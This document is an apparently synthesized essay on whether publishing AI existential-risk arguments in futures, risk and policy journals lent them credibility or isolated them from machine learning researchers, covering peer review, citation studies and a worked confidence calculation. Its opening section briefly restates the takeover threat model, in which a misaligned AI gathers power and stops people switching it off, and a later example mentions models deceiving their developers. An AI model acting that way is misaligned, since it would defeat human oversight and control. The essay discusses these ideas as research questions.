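# Publishing AI Catastrophe Arguments in Futures, Risk and Policy Journals: Credibility Gained and Costs Incurred

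## The journals, the papers and the two claims about them

Since the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers, risk analysts and futurists has argued in academic journals that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Much of this work appeared in journals of futures studies, risk analysis and public policy, where machine learning researchers seldom publish. Its supporters expected peer review to make the argument respectable. Critics reply that the referees at these journals could not judge claims about how AI systems work, and that the people who build such systems do not read the papers.

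The argument is roughly that AI companies are trying to build systems that do most intellectual work better than people can. Developers train such a system on data and feedback rather than writing out its goals, so the goals it ends up with may differ from the ones they wanted. More money, more computers and less interference help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system with the wrong goal would have a reason to gather power and to stop people from switching it off. If it succeeded, people might never regain control. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, point out that the popular version, in which a hastily built AI turns out to be indifferent to human values and wipes us out, closely follows the old flood myths, in which humanity's own failings bring on a single disaster. They add that the resemblance does not make the idea wrong. The resemblance does help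 explain why the idea's proponents wanted the backing of scholarly journals.

Two terms recur in the papers. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a long-lasting global dictatorship as one example of such a loss. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish existential catastrophes as those from which humanity does not recover. They also note that researchers have little data on events this rare or without any precedent. A referee for a paper on AI catastrophe therefore has few results to check and has to judge the reasoning.

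### Six journals and their referees

Six journals matter most here: *Futures*, *Foresight*, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, *Risk Analysis*, *Global Policy* and *AI & Society*. Below, "the policy journals" means these six.

*Foresight* follows the ordinary review procedure, which its publisher, Emerald, describes on the journal's page. The editor reads each manuscript first and may decline it without sending it to referees (a desk rejection). Manuscripts that pass go to at least two independent referees. The review is double-anonymous, meaning that authors and referees do not learn each other's names. The editor then accepts the paper, asks for revisions or declines it. Between June 2023 and May 2024, the journal accepted 18% of submissions.

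The journal is for futurists and "foresight practitioners", people who help organisations plan for the long term. Its editor-in-chief works at the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research, and its advisory board includes people from the Institute for Alternative Futures, the Millennium Project, UNESCO and the OECD. They are reasonable judges of a scenario exercise, but they may not catch a mistake about how a neural network learns.

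*Futures* is similar to *Foresight* in subject and readership, and it has published much of its work on catastrophe in special issues. In a special issue, guest editors gather papers on one theme and usually help to find the referees. Two existential risk researchers, Adrian Currie and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduced one such issue, and many of its papers began as talks at a conference that their own centre in Cambridge had organised. They thank the referees for useful criticism and the journal's editor-in-chief for guidance, so outsiders were also involved. Still, a special issue lets a small community help decide which of its own papers are published.

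*Technological Forecasting and Social Change* began in 1969. *From moon landing to metaverse* (Kraus, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from other futures journals by the central place it gives to technology. "Technology" here mostly means innovation and its management. Its two editors work at a school of government and an institute of technology management, according to R&D Today, and recent special issues covered family businesses, video games and low-carbon energy. The journal ranks very high, but the rankings that Kraus and colleagues report are for business, management and applied psychology, so a computer science department may not hold it in the same regard.

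*Risk Analysis* belongs to the Society for Risk Analysis (SRA). The journal describes its traditional focus as public health, safety and the environment, and also invites policy papers on global risks, listing supply chains and cybercrime as examples. Review is double-blind. Its *Author Guidelines* also allow "Perspectives", short papers that offer a fresh reading of existing evidence or theory without new data, which suits a subject with so little data. The editorial board listed on SRA's *Risk Analysis* page includes prominent risk researchers such as Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, known for studying how people perceive risk, alongside engineers and health scientists. It also includes the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

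*Global Policy*, at Durham University, has the most direct connection to government. According to its *Editorial Statement & Background*, it covers globally relevant risks and problems that countries can only solve together, and aims to inform senior policymakers as well as academics. A board of practitioners advises the academic editors. Policymakers also write for the journal, and its *Contribute* page lists 1,500-word practitioner commentaries among the article types it takes for peer review.

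The last of the six, *AI & Society*, dates from the 1980s and is the only one with AI in its title. The journal states outright in its scope statement that new technologies pose existential risk. It asks for a substantial argument about a technology's effects on society, and welcomes authors from the humanities and arts as well as from information technology. Full-length articles go through peer review, while the editorial board reviews the short opinion pieces in Curmudgeon Corner. Authors may propose reviewers. The journal reports a median of nine days from submission to first decision, against 102 days at *Foresight*, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Emerald defines the first decision at *Foresight* as the one made after editors read the referees' reports. Most referees need more than nine days, so the *AI & Society* median probably reflects many desk rejections.

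The critics' complaint is about technical review, the part of peer review that checks claims about how AI systems work and needs referees who know machine learning. The guidelines of *Foresight*, *Risk Analysis* and *AI & Society* cover length, anonymity and procedure, but none requires such a referee for a paper about AI. Editors may have found qualified referees anyway. Journals keep referees' names confidential, so outsiders usually have to judge the reviewing by the published papers.

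### Where alignment researchers publish

Technical alignment research, the mathematical and experimental work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, mostly appears elsewhere. The most prestigious outlets in machine learning are conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which is unusual among the sciences. These conferences have peer review, with fixed deadlines and decisions within a few months. The referees are machine learning researchers, often with a submission of their own in the same round.

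Most researchers do not wait even that long. They post a preprint, a public version of the paper that has not been peer reviewed and may never be, on the server arXiv. Moderators there check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not referee it. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish long research reports on their own websites. A lot of the argument about alignment takes place on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers criticize posts in the comments after publication.

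Specialists look for new work on forums, on arXiv and in conference proceedings, though these are not obviously better filters than journals. A forum post can be as speculative as anything in *Futures*, and no editor has to approve it. Someone who relies on arXiv and conference proceedings will probably never come across an article in *Foresight* unless a colleague links to it. By the time a journal has refereed and printed a paper about current AI systems, those systems may also be out of date.

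### What a citation can show

Most of the evidence on who uses these papers comes from citation databases. Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science each select the journals they cover, or index. Universities often treat indexing as a minimum standard when they hire or promote, so academics benefit more from publishing in indexed journals. *Foresight* and *AI & Society* are both in Scopus and in the Emerging Sources Citation Index, a part of Web of Science for journals that meet its quality standards but not the citation standards of its older indexes. *AI & Society* is also in DBLP and the ACM Digital Library, which computer scientists use. Jehn and colleagues built their study on OpenAlex, a free alternative to Scopus and Web of Science with similar scope.

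The databases also produce scores for whole journals. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the average number of citations that year to each article it published in the previous two years. In 2023 it was 2.3 for *Foresight* and 2.9 for *AI & Society*, and in 2021 it was 10.9 for *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. CiteScore, the Scopus equivalent, uses a four-year window. These averages are a poor guide to any one paper, because a few heavily cited articles can raise the score of a journal whose other articles are rarely cited.

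A raw citation count gives praise, refutation and passing mentions equal weight, and it includes self-citations. Scopus and Web of Science mainly index journals, books and conference proceedings, so they don't record an alignment researcher's long forum discussion of a *Futures* paper or a civil servant who reads the paper and never mentions it. For the questions here, the total matters less than the citation flow, which is the number and direction of citations from one body of literature to another.

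Another measure, bibliographic coupling, treats two papers as similar when their reference lists overlap. It is good for mapping a field, which is how Jehn and colleagues use it. But it shows only that two authors drew on the same works, not that either had read the other.

### From 2002 to 2023

Jehn and colleagues trace the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small online journal with roots in transhumanism, a movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. The venue was typical of the early field. According to Beard and Hobson, the separate worries about human extinction were first brought together by transhumanists who feared that uncontrolled AI could ruin the future they hoped for and kill everyone. Research institutes followed, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011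 and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* came out in *Global Policy* in 2013 and took the concept of existential risk from a transhumanist journal to one aimed at governments. Two years later Seth Baum, who heads GCRI, and the futures researcher Bruce Tonn edited a 96-page special issue of *Futures* titled "Confronting future catastrophic threats to humanity". Baum's own articles in the issue, listed on GCRI's *Publications* page, cover nuclear winter, refuges for survivors and the moral weight of the far future. None is about AI, so any standing the special issue gained went first to catastrophe research in general.

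In the *Futures* issue that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced, with papers from 2018, one group of contributors dissented. Writing about the Human Brain Project, they called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and a distraction from the problems of existing specialised AI. The two editors replied that attention to one kind of risk need not reduce attention to another.

By then *AI & Society* regularly published papers on the subject. Baum wrote articles there on promoting safe AI (2017), on reconciling the camps that worry about near-term and long-term AI (2018) and on whose values an AI should follow (2020). In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung argued there that AI could disempower humanity in the near term. The journal's other AI papers also multiplied, and most have nothing to do with catastrophe. A 2026 listing for the journal has 1,007 papers, and those at the top deal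 with trust in chatbots, police use of AI, biased museum collections and AI art. The rising number of AI papers in the journal therefore doesn't measure interest in extinction. Jehn and colleagues do find growth in the wider literature on global catastrophic and existential risk, from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

In 2023 the argument became famous through two public statements, neither of them a journal article. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind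 and Anthropic. These statements make the journals' influence harder to measure, because a professor or minister who began to take the risk seriously after that spring may have been responding to Hinton rather than to a paper. Earlier evidence is less affected by this problem.

### Two claims and four audiences

Supporters claim that the policy journals gave the argument credibility. If they are right, outsiders should cite, trust or use a paper more because of where it appeared. This is hard to test, since a well-cited article in *Global Policy* may be cited because its author is famous or its idea is good, and might have been cited just as often if it had been a preprint. The best evidence would compare similar papers that differ only in venue, or show readers the same text attributed to different venues.

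Critics claim that the journals isolated the work. If so, most citations to these papers should come from the same specialty, and few from machine learning researchers. But every small specialty cites itself a great deal, so a high share of internal citations proves little until someone compares it with the share in other fields of similar size. Even an unusually high share would not show that the journals caused the isolation, because machine learning researchers might have ignored the same arguments in any venue.

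The two claims can both be true, since a paper could win over ethicists and lawyers while alignment researchers never hear of it. They can also both be false, if outsiders read the papers but would have trusted them just as much if they had been preprints. Legitimacy, meaning an audience's willingness to treat a work as serious scholarship, has to be examined separately for each audience.

A journal's name should matter most to academics in general, since their own careers depend on where they publish. Scopus also records when they cite a paper. Machine learning researchers judge prestige by different venues, and an article in *Risk Analysis* has no standing among them. The isolation claim is mainly about these researchers.

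Funders decide whether the research continues. Some were already convinced of its importance. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the Cambridge conference behind the second *Futures* issue, and Beard and Hobson describe effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, as a substantial source of resources for the field. Support from a funder with no prior commitment would be better evidence of credibility. Policymakers may care that a claim has passed peer review even if they do not know the difference between journals. If they use a paper, the signs are most likely to be footnotes in a government report or invitations to testify.

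## Arguments for and against publishing AI risk work in policy journals

In early 2011 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was about ten years old and had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals. Its leading thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on what he called Friendly AI, or AI with goals that are good for people, and published his results online. Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently quit an IT job to work on the same problem, thought the institute was missing out by not publishing in journals, and explained why in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011). By the end of that year he was running the institute.

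Muehlhauser had read, by his own estimate, about 80% of the literature on machine ethics. He thought the field still hadn't reached the point Yudkowsky had reached by 2001, and he partly blamed the institute for never explaining its work in the field's vocabulary or journals. Whether or not he was right about who was ahead, specialists were already ignoring this work when it was only on the web. Publishing in policy journals therefore can't have started the work's isolation from specialists, though it may have prolonged it.

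### Five reasons for and four against

He gave five reasons to publish. Many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would value the institute more if it published some journal articles. Its views would look more academically credible and "less cult-like". Short refereed answers to common questions, such as why nobody should simply program an AI to maximize human happiness, would save newcomers from reading dozens of interlinked blog posts. Publication might also draw in some very able people, such as Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a researcher interested in machine ethics who had perhaps never heard of Yudkowsky, or had no time to risk on work that had not been peer reviewed. Finally, publication would invite criticism, some of it correct.

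Most of the post explains how to write such a paper, but it also shows that peer review can catch errors in an argument, a benefit that has little to do with prestige. Muehlhauser's example is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky explained "volition" with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Someone who wrongly guesses that the diamond is in box A will choose A, but in Yudkowsky's sense they want box B. Philosophers already called this informed desire and had a large literature on it. They would also distinguish correcting a mistake about where the diamond is from changing whether the person wants diamonds at all, which Yudkowsky ran together. A referee in philosophy would probably have caught this.

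In April 2011 Muehlhauser posted a much shorter list, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He argued that web versions, including Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have drawn more attention and done more good than journal versions. Journal articles also took a lot of time, money and expertise, and had to get past editors and referees who disliked novelty. He thought it was easier to work with established academics and influence them, as his colleague Carl Shulman was doing.

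Readers responded to both lists in the comments. One reported a philosophy dissertation at Rutgers that named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a 2001 web document. So at least once, an idea reached a strong department without being published in a journal. Another reader asked why the popularity of Bostrom's preprints was a reason not to publish, given that the preprints presumably went on to appear in journals. That objection seems right, since an author can post a paper online and also submit it to a journal. The popularity of web versions is a reason to post a free copy, and the real argument against journals is the extra work they require.

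### What papers are good for

A year later Alyssa Vance, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in *Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum* (2012) that papers take months or years to appear, that hardly anyone reads them, that most people outside universities can't access them, and that referees reward conformity.

Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. He replied that almost all discussion of Friendly AI happened outside papers, and that a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and two others had just covered more ground than a 20-page paper could. He also said that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. But he still wanted papers, because busy scientists use peer review to decide what to read, and because writing for a journal forced him to be clear and to connect his claims to existing research. He did not list producing original research as a reason.

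Vance was sure that some very able people had refused to read the institute's work because it wasn't peer reviewed, but he suspected that most of them had other reasons and would not take the institute seriously anyway. Muehlhauser replied that he was not yet in a position to share his evidence. Earlier, when Vance asked who had come to the subject through a paper, Muehlhauser had named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who both came through Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Both became influential, and Matheny later ran the think tank RAND. This is decent evidence that a paper can recruit people, but much weaker evidence that publishing in a journal helps, because Bostrom also kept his papers on his own website and the two men may not have cared who had refereed this one.

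When the post reached the technology forum Hacker News, several academics objected that nobody uses papers for discussion. They said that researchers talk at conferences and by email, then record the result in a paper. One quoted an old guide for students at MIT's AI laboratory, which described a good idea circulating privately as a draft and reaching a journal three years after its author had it. Vance conceded that the complaints applied mainly to philosophy papers and less to experimental and mathematical ones. But a philosopher in the thread did not mind delay even in philosophy, because the works he had criticized in his dissertation were 10 to 16 years old and still being discussed.

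Delay therefore matters more for papers about current AI systems, which go out of date quickly, than for arguments about what we owe to future generations, which lose little relevance in two years.

### Which reasons apply to policy journals

Muehlhauser was thinking of philosophy and cognitive science. He suggested *Minds and Machines* as a realistic target and the *Journal of Philosophy* as a long shot. He advised newcomers to begin with established but less prestigious journals, and a list of suitable journals in the comments includes *AI & Society*, but no other policy journals are mentioned. Anyone who uses his reasons to defend publishing a paper in *Foresight* therefore has to check that they apply there.

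The donor argument applies about as well here as before. Few donors could rank *Futures* against *Minds and Machines*, and a paper in either looks better on a grant application than a blog post. Publication also adds credibility, but only with audiences that respect the journal. A minister's adviser may even give more weight to a paper in *Global Policy* than to one in a leading philosophy journal.

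Whether these journals can review the standard answers well depends on the question. "Why would a government allow anyone to build this?" is a natural question for a policy journal, and its referees can judge the answer. The question about maximizing happiness is philosophical, and *AI & Society* could probably find referees for it. But judging an answer to "why can't the developers just train the bad behaviour away?" requires a referee who has trained a model.

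Of the arguments for publishing, the hope of attracting able researchers applies least to policy journals. It depends on talented people coming across the paper where they already look. A machine ethicist such as Lokhorst might well browse *AI & Society*, but a machine learning engineer won't browse *Foresight*. A conference or arXiv is therefore a better place to recruit alignment researchers.

Another difficulty with inviting criticism is that critics may be unable to publish. The philosopher David Thorstad, who writes papers against the case for existential risk from AI, says leading journals most often reject them because referees or editors think the positions he criticizes are too weak to deserve a reply. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* turned down his paper on power-seeking AI, calling some of the arguments it addressed "silly napkin-math" and worrying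 that a published rebuttal could lend them legitimacy. If such views are common, an AI risk paper in a policy journal may go unanswered because good critics think it is beneath them, and readers could mistake the silence for agreement. The rejection also gives some support to the case for publishing, since at least one editor believed that a respected journal gives standing to whatever it discusses, even what it attacks. However, Thorstad is describing his own rejections, and what happens in philosophy of science may not apply to risk analysis.

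The time and effort that publishing takes is an argument against submitting to any journal, but it deters some authors more than others. Academics need publications for their careers and will put up with a lot; Vance knew of a case that took hundreds of hours over a year. Muehlhauser said his institute would go elsewhere if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve the paper. An independent institute can do this, but its papers will then tend to end up at journals whose referees ask for less.

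Aversion to novelty is the one reason that is weaker in policy journals. Futures journals exist to publish speculation about things that haven't happened, so their referees can hardly reject a paper for being speculative. Authors also had few other places to publish. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Futures*, wrote that earlier work on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. Critics would object that referees who are open to novelty may also be less strict about errors.

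An author can both influence established academics and publish in a policy journal. For technical claims, influencing academics is probably the better route, because a co-author who knows machine learning checks the paper before any referee sees it.

### Thorstad's defence of peer review

In 2023 Thorstad made a more general case for peer review, aimed at effective altruists who publish on blogs, podcasts and forums. He argued that forum comments come too late to stop a bad post and that specialists seldom write them. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid academics to review its reports, but Thorstad thought that even these reviewers could not in practice block a report, since publication was virtually certain. Some of their reviews were unenthusiastic, and Thorstad notes that the foundation did not always act on them.

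His central argument is that journals give readers a reason to trust specialist papers, which few can check for themselves, by finding people who can. When scholars see confident claims about AI killing everyone in outlets without such a check, most decide that the work isn't worth reading. He cites a survey in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary and 89% said it had improved their own last paper. Support from people who made their careers under the system is not surprising, but the 89% figure is harder to dismiss because it concerns a paper they know well.

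Thorstad also says that a blog post takes him about four hours and a paper about four months. The papers are better, but some of the difference in quality comes from the extra time rather than from refereeing.

He relies on two studies for evidence that referees can recognize good work. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that review panels scored better produced more. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, and the pattern held after they controlled for the applicant's publication record, institution and career stage.

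The second study, *What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017), matched anonymized submissions to four leading economics journals with each paper's later citations. Papers that referees recommended more strongly tended to get more citations. But among papers with equal ratings, those by authors with long publication records were cited more, which means either that referees held these authors to a higher standard or that economists cite famous people too much. Card and DellaVigna asked specialists to compare matched pairs of papers and found no sign of excess citation, which suggests that the referees were harder on well-published authors.

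The grant study has held up less well. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data using only the 102,740 grants in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would rank them correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

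Even so, Fang and colleagues accept that panels can pick out extremely strong applications, and they report general agreement that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) similarly concludes from the two analyses that reviewers may be able to spot the top 2% and the poor performers but be close to guessing in between.

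Both analyses may understate how well reviewers can predict results. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that NIH funds only a narrow band of applications, which tends to hide any relationship between scores and results. The few it funds despite worse scores are not a random sample, and its staff negotiate with applicants to fix the problems that reviewers found. If the reviewers' comments turn a weak project into a good one, their poor score will look like a bad prediction.

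### Do these results carry over?

The findings of these two studies probably don't extend very far to AI papers in *Risk Analysis* or *Foresight*, because the referees in both studies knew the subject. NIH panels consist of experts in the research they score, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the four journals that Card and DellaVigna used, can ask almost any economist in the world for a report. Neither study compares such referees with people from a neighbouring field, which is the comparison that matters for an AI paper in a policy journal. The studies show roughly how well review works under good conditions, but not how quickly it gets worse as referees' expertise declines.

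Thorstad's argument has the same limit, as he more or less acknowledges. He defends review by leading specialists in the manuscript's topic, who usually have a doctorate and several publications in the field. A scholar of international institutions meets this standard when reviewing a proposal for an international AI agency, but not when reviewing a claim about how reinforcement learning shapes a model's goals. His argument therefore supports publishing some AI risk papers in policy journals and may count against publishing others there.

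Citations are also a flawed measure of success. Economics is a large field whose members often disagree, so a widely cited paper has usually been useful to people with different views. In a small field, the people who referee a paper may also be the ones who later cite it. Their reports would then predict citations very well even if the whole group shared a mistake about AI.

The modest finding that reviewers catch serious flaws seems the most likely to carry over to policy journals. But reviewers only catch flaws they can recognize, and a futurist would have trouble telling a false claim about neural networks from a true one if it was stated confidently and had a citation.

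### Currie on scientific incentives

Adrian Currie, the philosopher who co-edited one of the *Futures* special issues, thinks strict refereeing can harm research on existential risk, whereas the arguments so far treat it as a good thing that policy journals may lack. His paper *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* distinguishes a "cold" search for answers, in which researchers work methodically through the ideas closest to what they already believe, from a "hot" search, in which they jump to distant ones. He calls a research community creative to the extent that it explores widely.

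He argues that modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists need their peers' approval to get jobs, grants and publications, and he quotes an estimate that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Someone in that position would be unwise to take a risk on a strange topic. Some subjects are also what the philosopher Huw Price calls reputation traps, so disreputable that a scientist loses standing just by considering them with an open mind. And because the best-regarded journals in a discipline publish work on its core topics, work that crosses disciplines ends up in less-regarded journals, which makes it worse for a career.

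This matters little if the answers lie close to what people already know. Currie thinks existential risk is different because the events have no precedent, they involve many interacting systems, and researchers don't have a full list of the possible dangers. A community that only checks ideas close to existing knowledge could miss the one that matters. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit its problem, and he considers science badly adapted to existential risk.

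The critics suspect that so much AI risk work appeared in policy journals because authors wanted lenient referees. Currie's account offers a kinder explanation, which is that computer science and philosophy journals had no place for papers that combined computer science, ethics and policy. Under either explanation, the papers would appear in much the same journals, so the list of venues doesn't show which is right. The papers' rejection histories would help to tell them apart.

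Isolation might even have an advantage. Currie discusses models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists choose between two options without knowing which is better. If everyone sees everyone else's results, the whole group may settle on the worse option after a run of bad luck. Limiting the results each scientist sees keeps more of them trying both. Similarly, a literature cut off from machine learning could keep alive an idea that the field had dismissed too early. But this requires many separate groups with different views, and one small group that mostly reads its own papers is closer to the herd that Currie criticizes.

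His argument is informal, and he describes his list of the causes of conservatism as speculative. His definition of creativity measures how far an idea is from current belief, not how good it is, and he admits that it doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. That is a serious gap here, because critics of the policy journals object that nobody sorted the good ideas from the bad, not that the ideas are far from current belief.

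Currie also argues for caution because early work on existential risk will get a lot wrong, a problem that supporters of publication rarely mention. Policymakers might act rashly on this work, or the public might lose trust in the field after a string of false alarms. If a journal's name makes people take papers more seriously, they will also take mistaken papers more seriously.

Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* appeared in a special issue of *Studies in the History and Philosophy of Science* that he also edited. Anonymous referees reviewed it, and he thanks them.

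### What an acceptance tells the reader

A small calculation shows why the referees' expertise matters so much. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a journal receives 200 papers, each making a technical claim about AI, and half of the claims are sound. Before review, a reader should be 50% confident in any one of them. Expert referees accept 40% of the sound papers and 5% of the unsound ones, so the journal publishes 40 sound papers and 5 unsound ones. A reader who knows only that a paper passed review should be 40/45, or about 89%, confident in its claim.

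If referees who don't know machine learning review the same 200 papers, they also accept 40% of the sound ones, but they miss many of the errors and accept 30% of the unsound ones. The journal then prints 40 sound papers and 30 unsound ones, and the reader's confidence rises only to 40/70, or 57%.

In general, if a share *p* of submissions is sound and referees accept a share *a* of the sound ones and *b* of the unsound ones, the reader's confidence after acceptance is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given *p*, the result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 8 for the experts and 1.33 for the others. How hard it is to get into the journal makes no difference by itself. The third row of the table shows a journal that accepts 18% of everything, the same rate as *Foresight* reports, with referees who can't tell sound technical claims from unsound ones. (The real journal's referees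 may be much better than that.)

| Referees | Accept, of 100 sound | Accept, of 100 unsound | Confidence after acceptance | Confidence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 | 5 | 89% | 39% |
| Without the expertise | 40 | 30 | 57% | 46% |
| Unable to tell | 18 | 18 | 50% | 50% |

The last column is relevant to a saying, quoted by a commenter under Muehlhauser's second post, that unrefereed work deserves no more attention than a crank's ramblings. In this example, even the expert referees reject 60 sound papers, so a claim they rejected still has a 39% chance of being right. Rejection by the other referees is almost no evidence of whether a claim is right.

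These results also depend on the assumption that 50% of submissions are sound. If authors learn that a journal is lenient on technical claims, they may send it their weaker ones. If only 10% of submissions are sound, acceptance by experts raises confidence to 47%, and acceptance by the other referees raises it to just 13%.

Most AI risk papers in policy journals make more than one kind of claim. Imagine a paper which argues that governments should license the largest AI training runs because models above a certain size will start to deceive their developers. A referee who studies regulation can properly check the licensing argument, including whether other industries have used such licences, who would enforce them, and whether the author has read the literature. Acceptance might well justify 89% confidence in that argument, but it justifies 57% confidence in the claim about deception, which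 is outside the referee's expertise.

The paper's argument depends on both claims. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.89 × 0.57, or about 51%. That is twice the reader's initial 25%, but far below the confidence people usually place in a peer-reviewed paper. A busy official who reads the abstract will probably give the whole paper a level of confidence that is justified only for the licensing argument. Machine learning conferences have the opposite weakness, because their referees could check the claim about deception but might approve a licensing scheme that no government could run.

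An editor can fix much of this by adding one referee who knows machine learning. This works best for claims about existing systems, such as the claim that a particular training method has made models deceptive in experiments. It works less well for claims about systems that nobody has built, on which machine learning researchers disagree. Experts are probably wrong about those claims more than 5% of the time.

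## Who cites these papers

Jehn and colleagues made the first systematic study of citations in research on existential and global catastrophic risk. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex for documents with the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, the full text. The search returned 3,437 documents, many of them irrelevant because people also use "existential risk" for other things, such as the threat an illness poses to a patient.

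They first dropped documents whose references barely overlapped with those of any other document, along with clusters of five or fewer. The nine authors then read titles and abstracts from the remaining clusters and removed eight that most of them considered off-topic, and later three small ones with hardly any relevant papers. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, about a third of the original results. Several of the authors work at organisations that produce much of this research, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. They are qualified to judge which papers are relevant, but they were also deciding which of their colleagues' work belonged in the field.

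### Sorting papers by their references

The clusters come from bibliographic coupling, which in its simplest form counts the references two papers share. Jehn and colleagues used fractional counting, which gives less weight to references that many papers cite.

Suppose two papers share three references. In the whole dataset, 4 documents cite the first reference, 10 cite the second and 20 cite the third. A simple count gives the two papers a link strength of 3. Fractional counting adds 1/*n* for each shared reference, where *n* is the number of documents in the dataset that cite it, so the link strength is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40.

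The rarest reference in this example counts five times as much as the most common one. This makes sense because two authors who both cite an obscure paper on growing food without sunlight are probably working on the same problem, whereas many authors cite Bostrom's 2002 paper for its definition of existential risk, whatever they are writing about. The program VOSviewer then sorted the documents into clusters with stronger links within them than between them.

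### Authors, books and journals

The ten clusters cover the field's foundational texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. AI has the most papers, with climate change close behind. The field has grown since 2010, except in 2020, when output rose only on pandemics. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers had switched to COVID-19. Some documents mention catastrophic risk only in passing, but a separate, hand-checked bibliography shows the same upward trend.

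Growth is weak evidence about isolation, since a closed circle can also write more papers every year. Authorship is more informative. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, have written the most documents. A small group of authors wrote most of the papers in two clusters, foundational texts and food security. Jehn and colleagues did not find this in the other eight clusters, which include AI.

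That counts somewhat against the idea that AI risk papers come from a few people who cite each other. But the AI cluster is a loose collection that includes papers arguing that the risk is overstated, papers on whether the law should treat an AI as a person, and papers on the use of AI in government offices. A lawyer who mentions existential risk in passing adds a new name to the cluster without engaging much with the argument. Jehn and colleagues note that other fields often take up the idea as a talking point rather than as their main subject.

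The most prominent works by citations and OpenAlex's relevance score are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), though Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has more citations than any of them. Three of these four are books, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small transhumanist journal, rather than in a policy journal. The comparison is a bit unfair, because successful books often collect far more citations than articles do, and *Superintelligence* was a bestseller. Still, the best-known works in the field became well known without being published in *Futures* or *Global Policy*.

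*Futures* and *AI & Society* are among the most common journals in the dataset as a whole. When Jehn and colleagues split the results by cluster, however, *Futures* appeared only among the foundational texts, and *AI & Society* only in the AI and "Reasoning and risk" clusters. A paper's references decide its cluster, so a *Futures* article about AI that mostly cited Bostrom and Ord would count as foundational, and *Futures* may still have published work on AI. Even so, the split suggests that the two journals serve different groups of authors, and that *AI & Society* is the better place to start when assessing how well policy journals handled AI.

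Jehn and colleagues suggest that the field may need its own journal and conferences. They also want stronger links with neighbouring disciplines, and these two aims may conflict. A dedicated journal could build up a good pool of referees, but machine learning researchers who never read *Futures* would have even less reason to read a journal of existential risk.

### What the search leaves out

The study covers only documents that use one of the two search phrases. Jehn and colleagues chose this limit to follow research that focuses directly on these risks, and they acknowledge that the relevant literature is much larger. Such a search can miss a lot. Nuclear war, which scholars have studied for decades, has no cluster of its own, presumably because most of those scholars never use either phrase.

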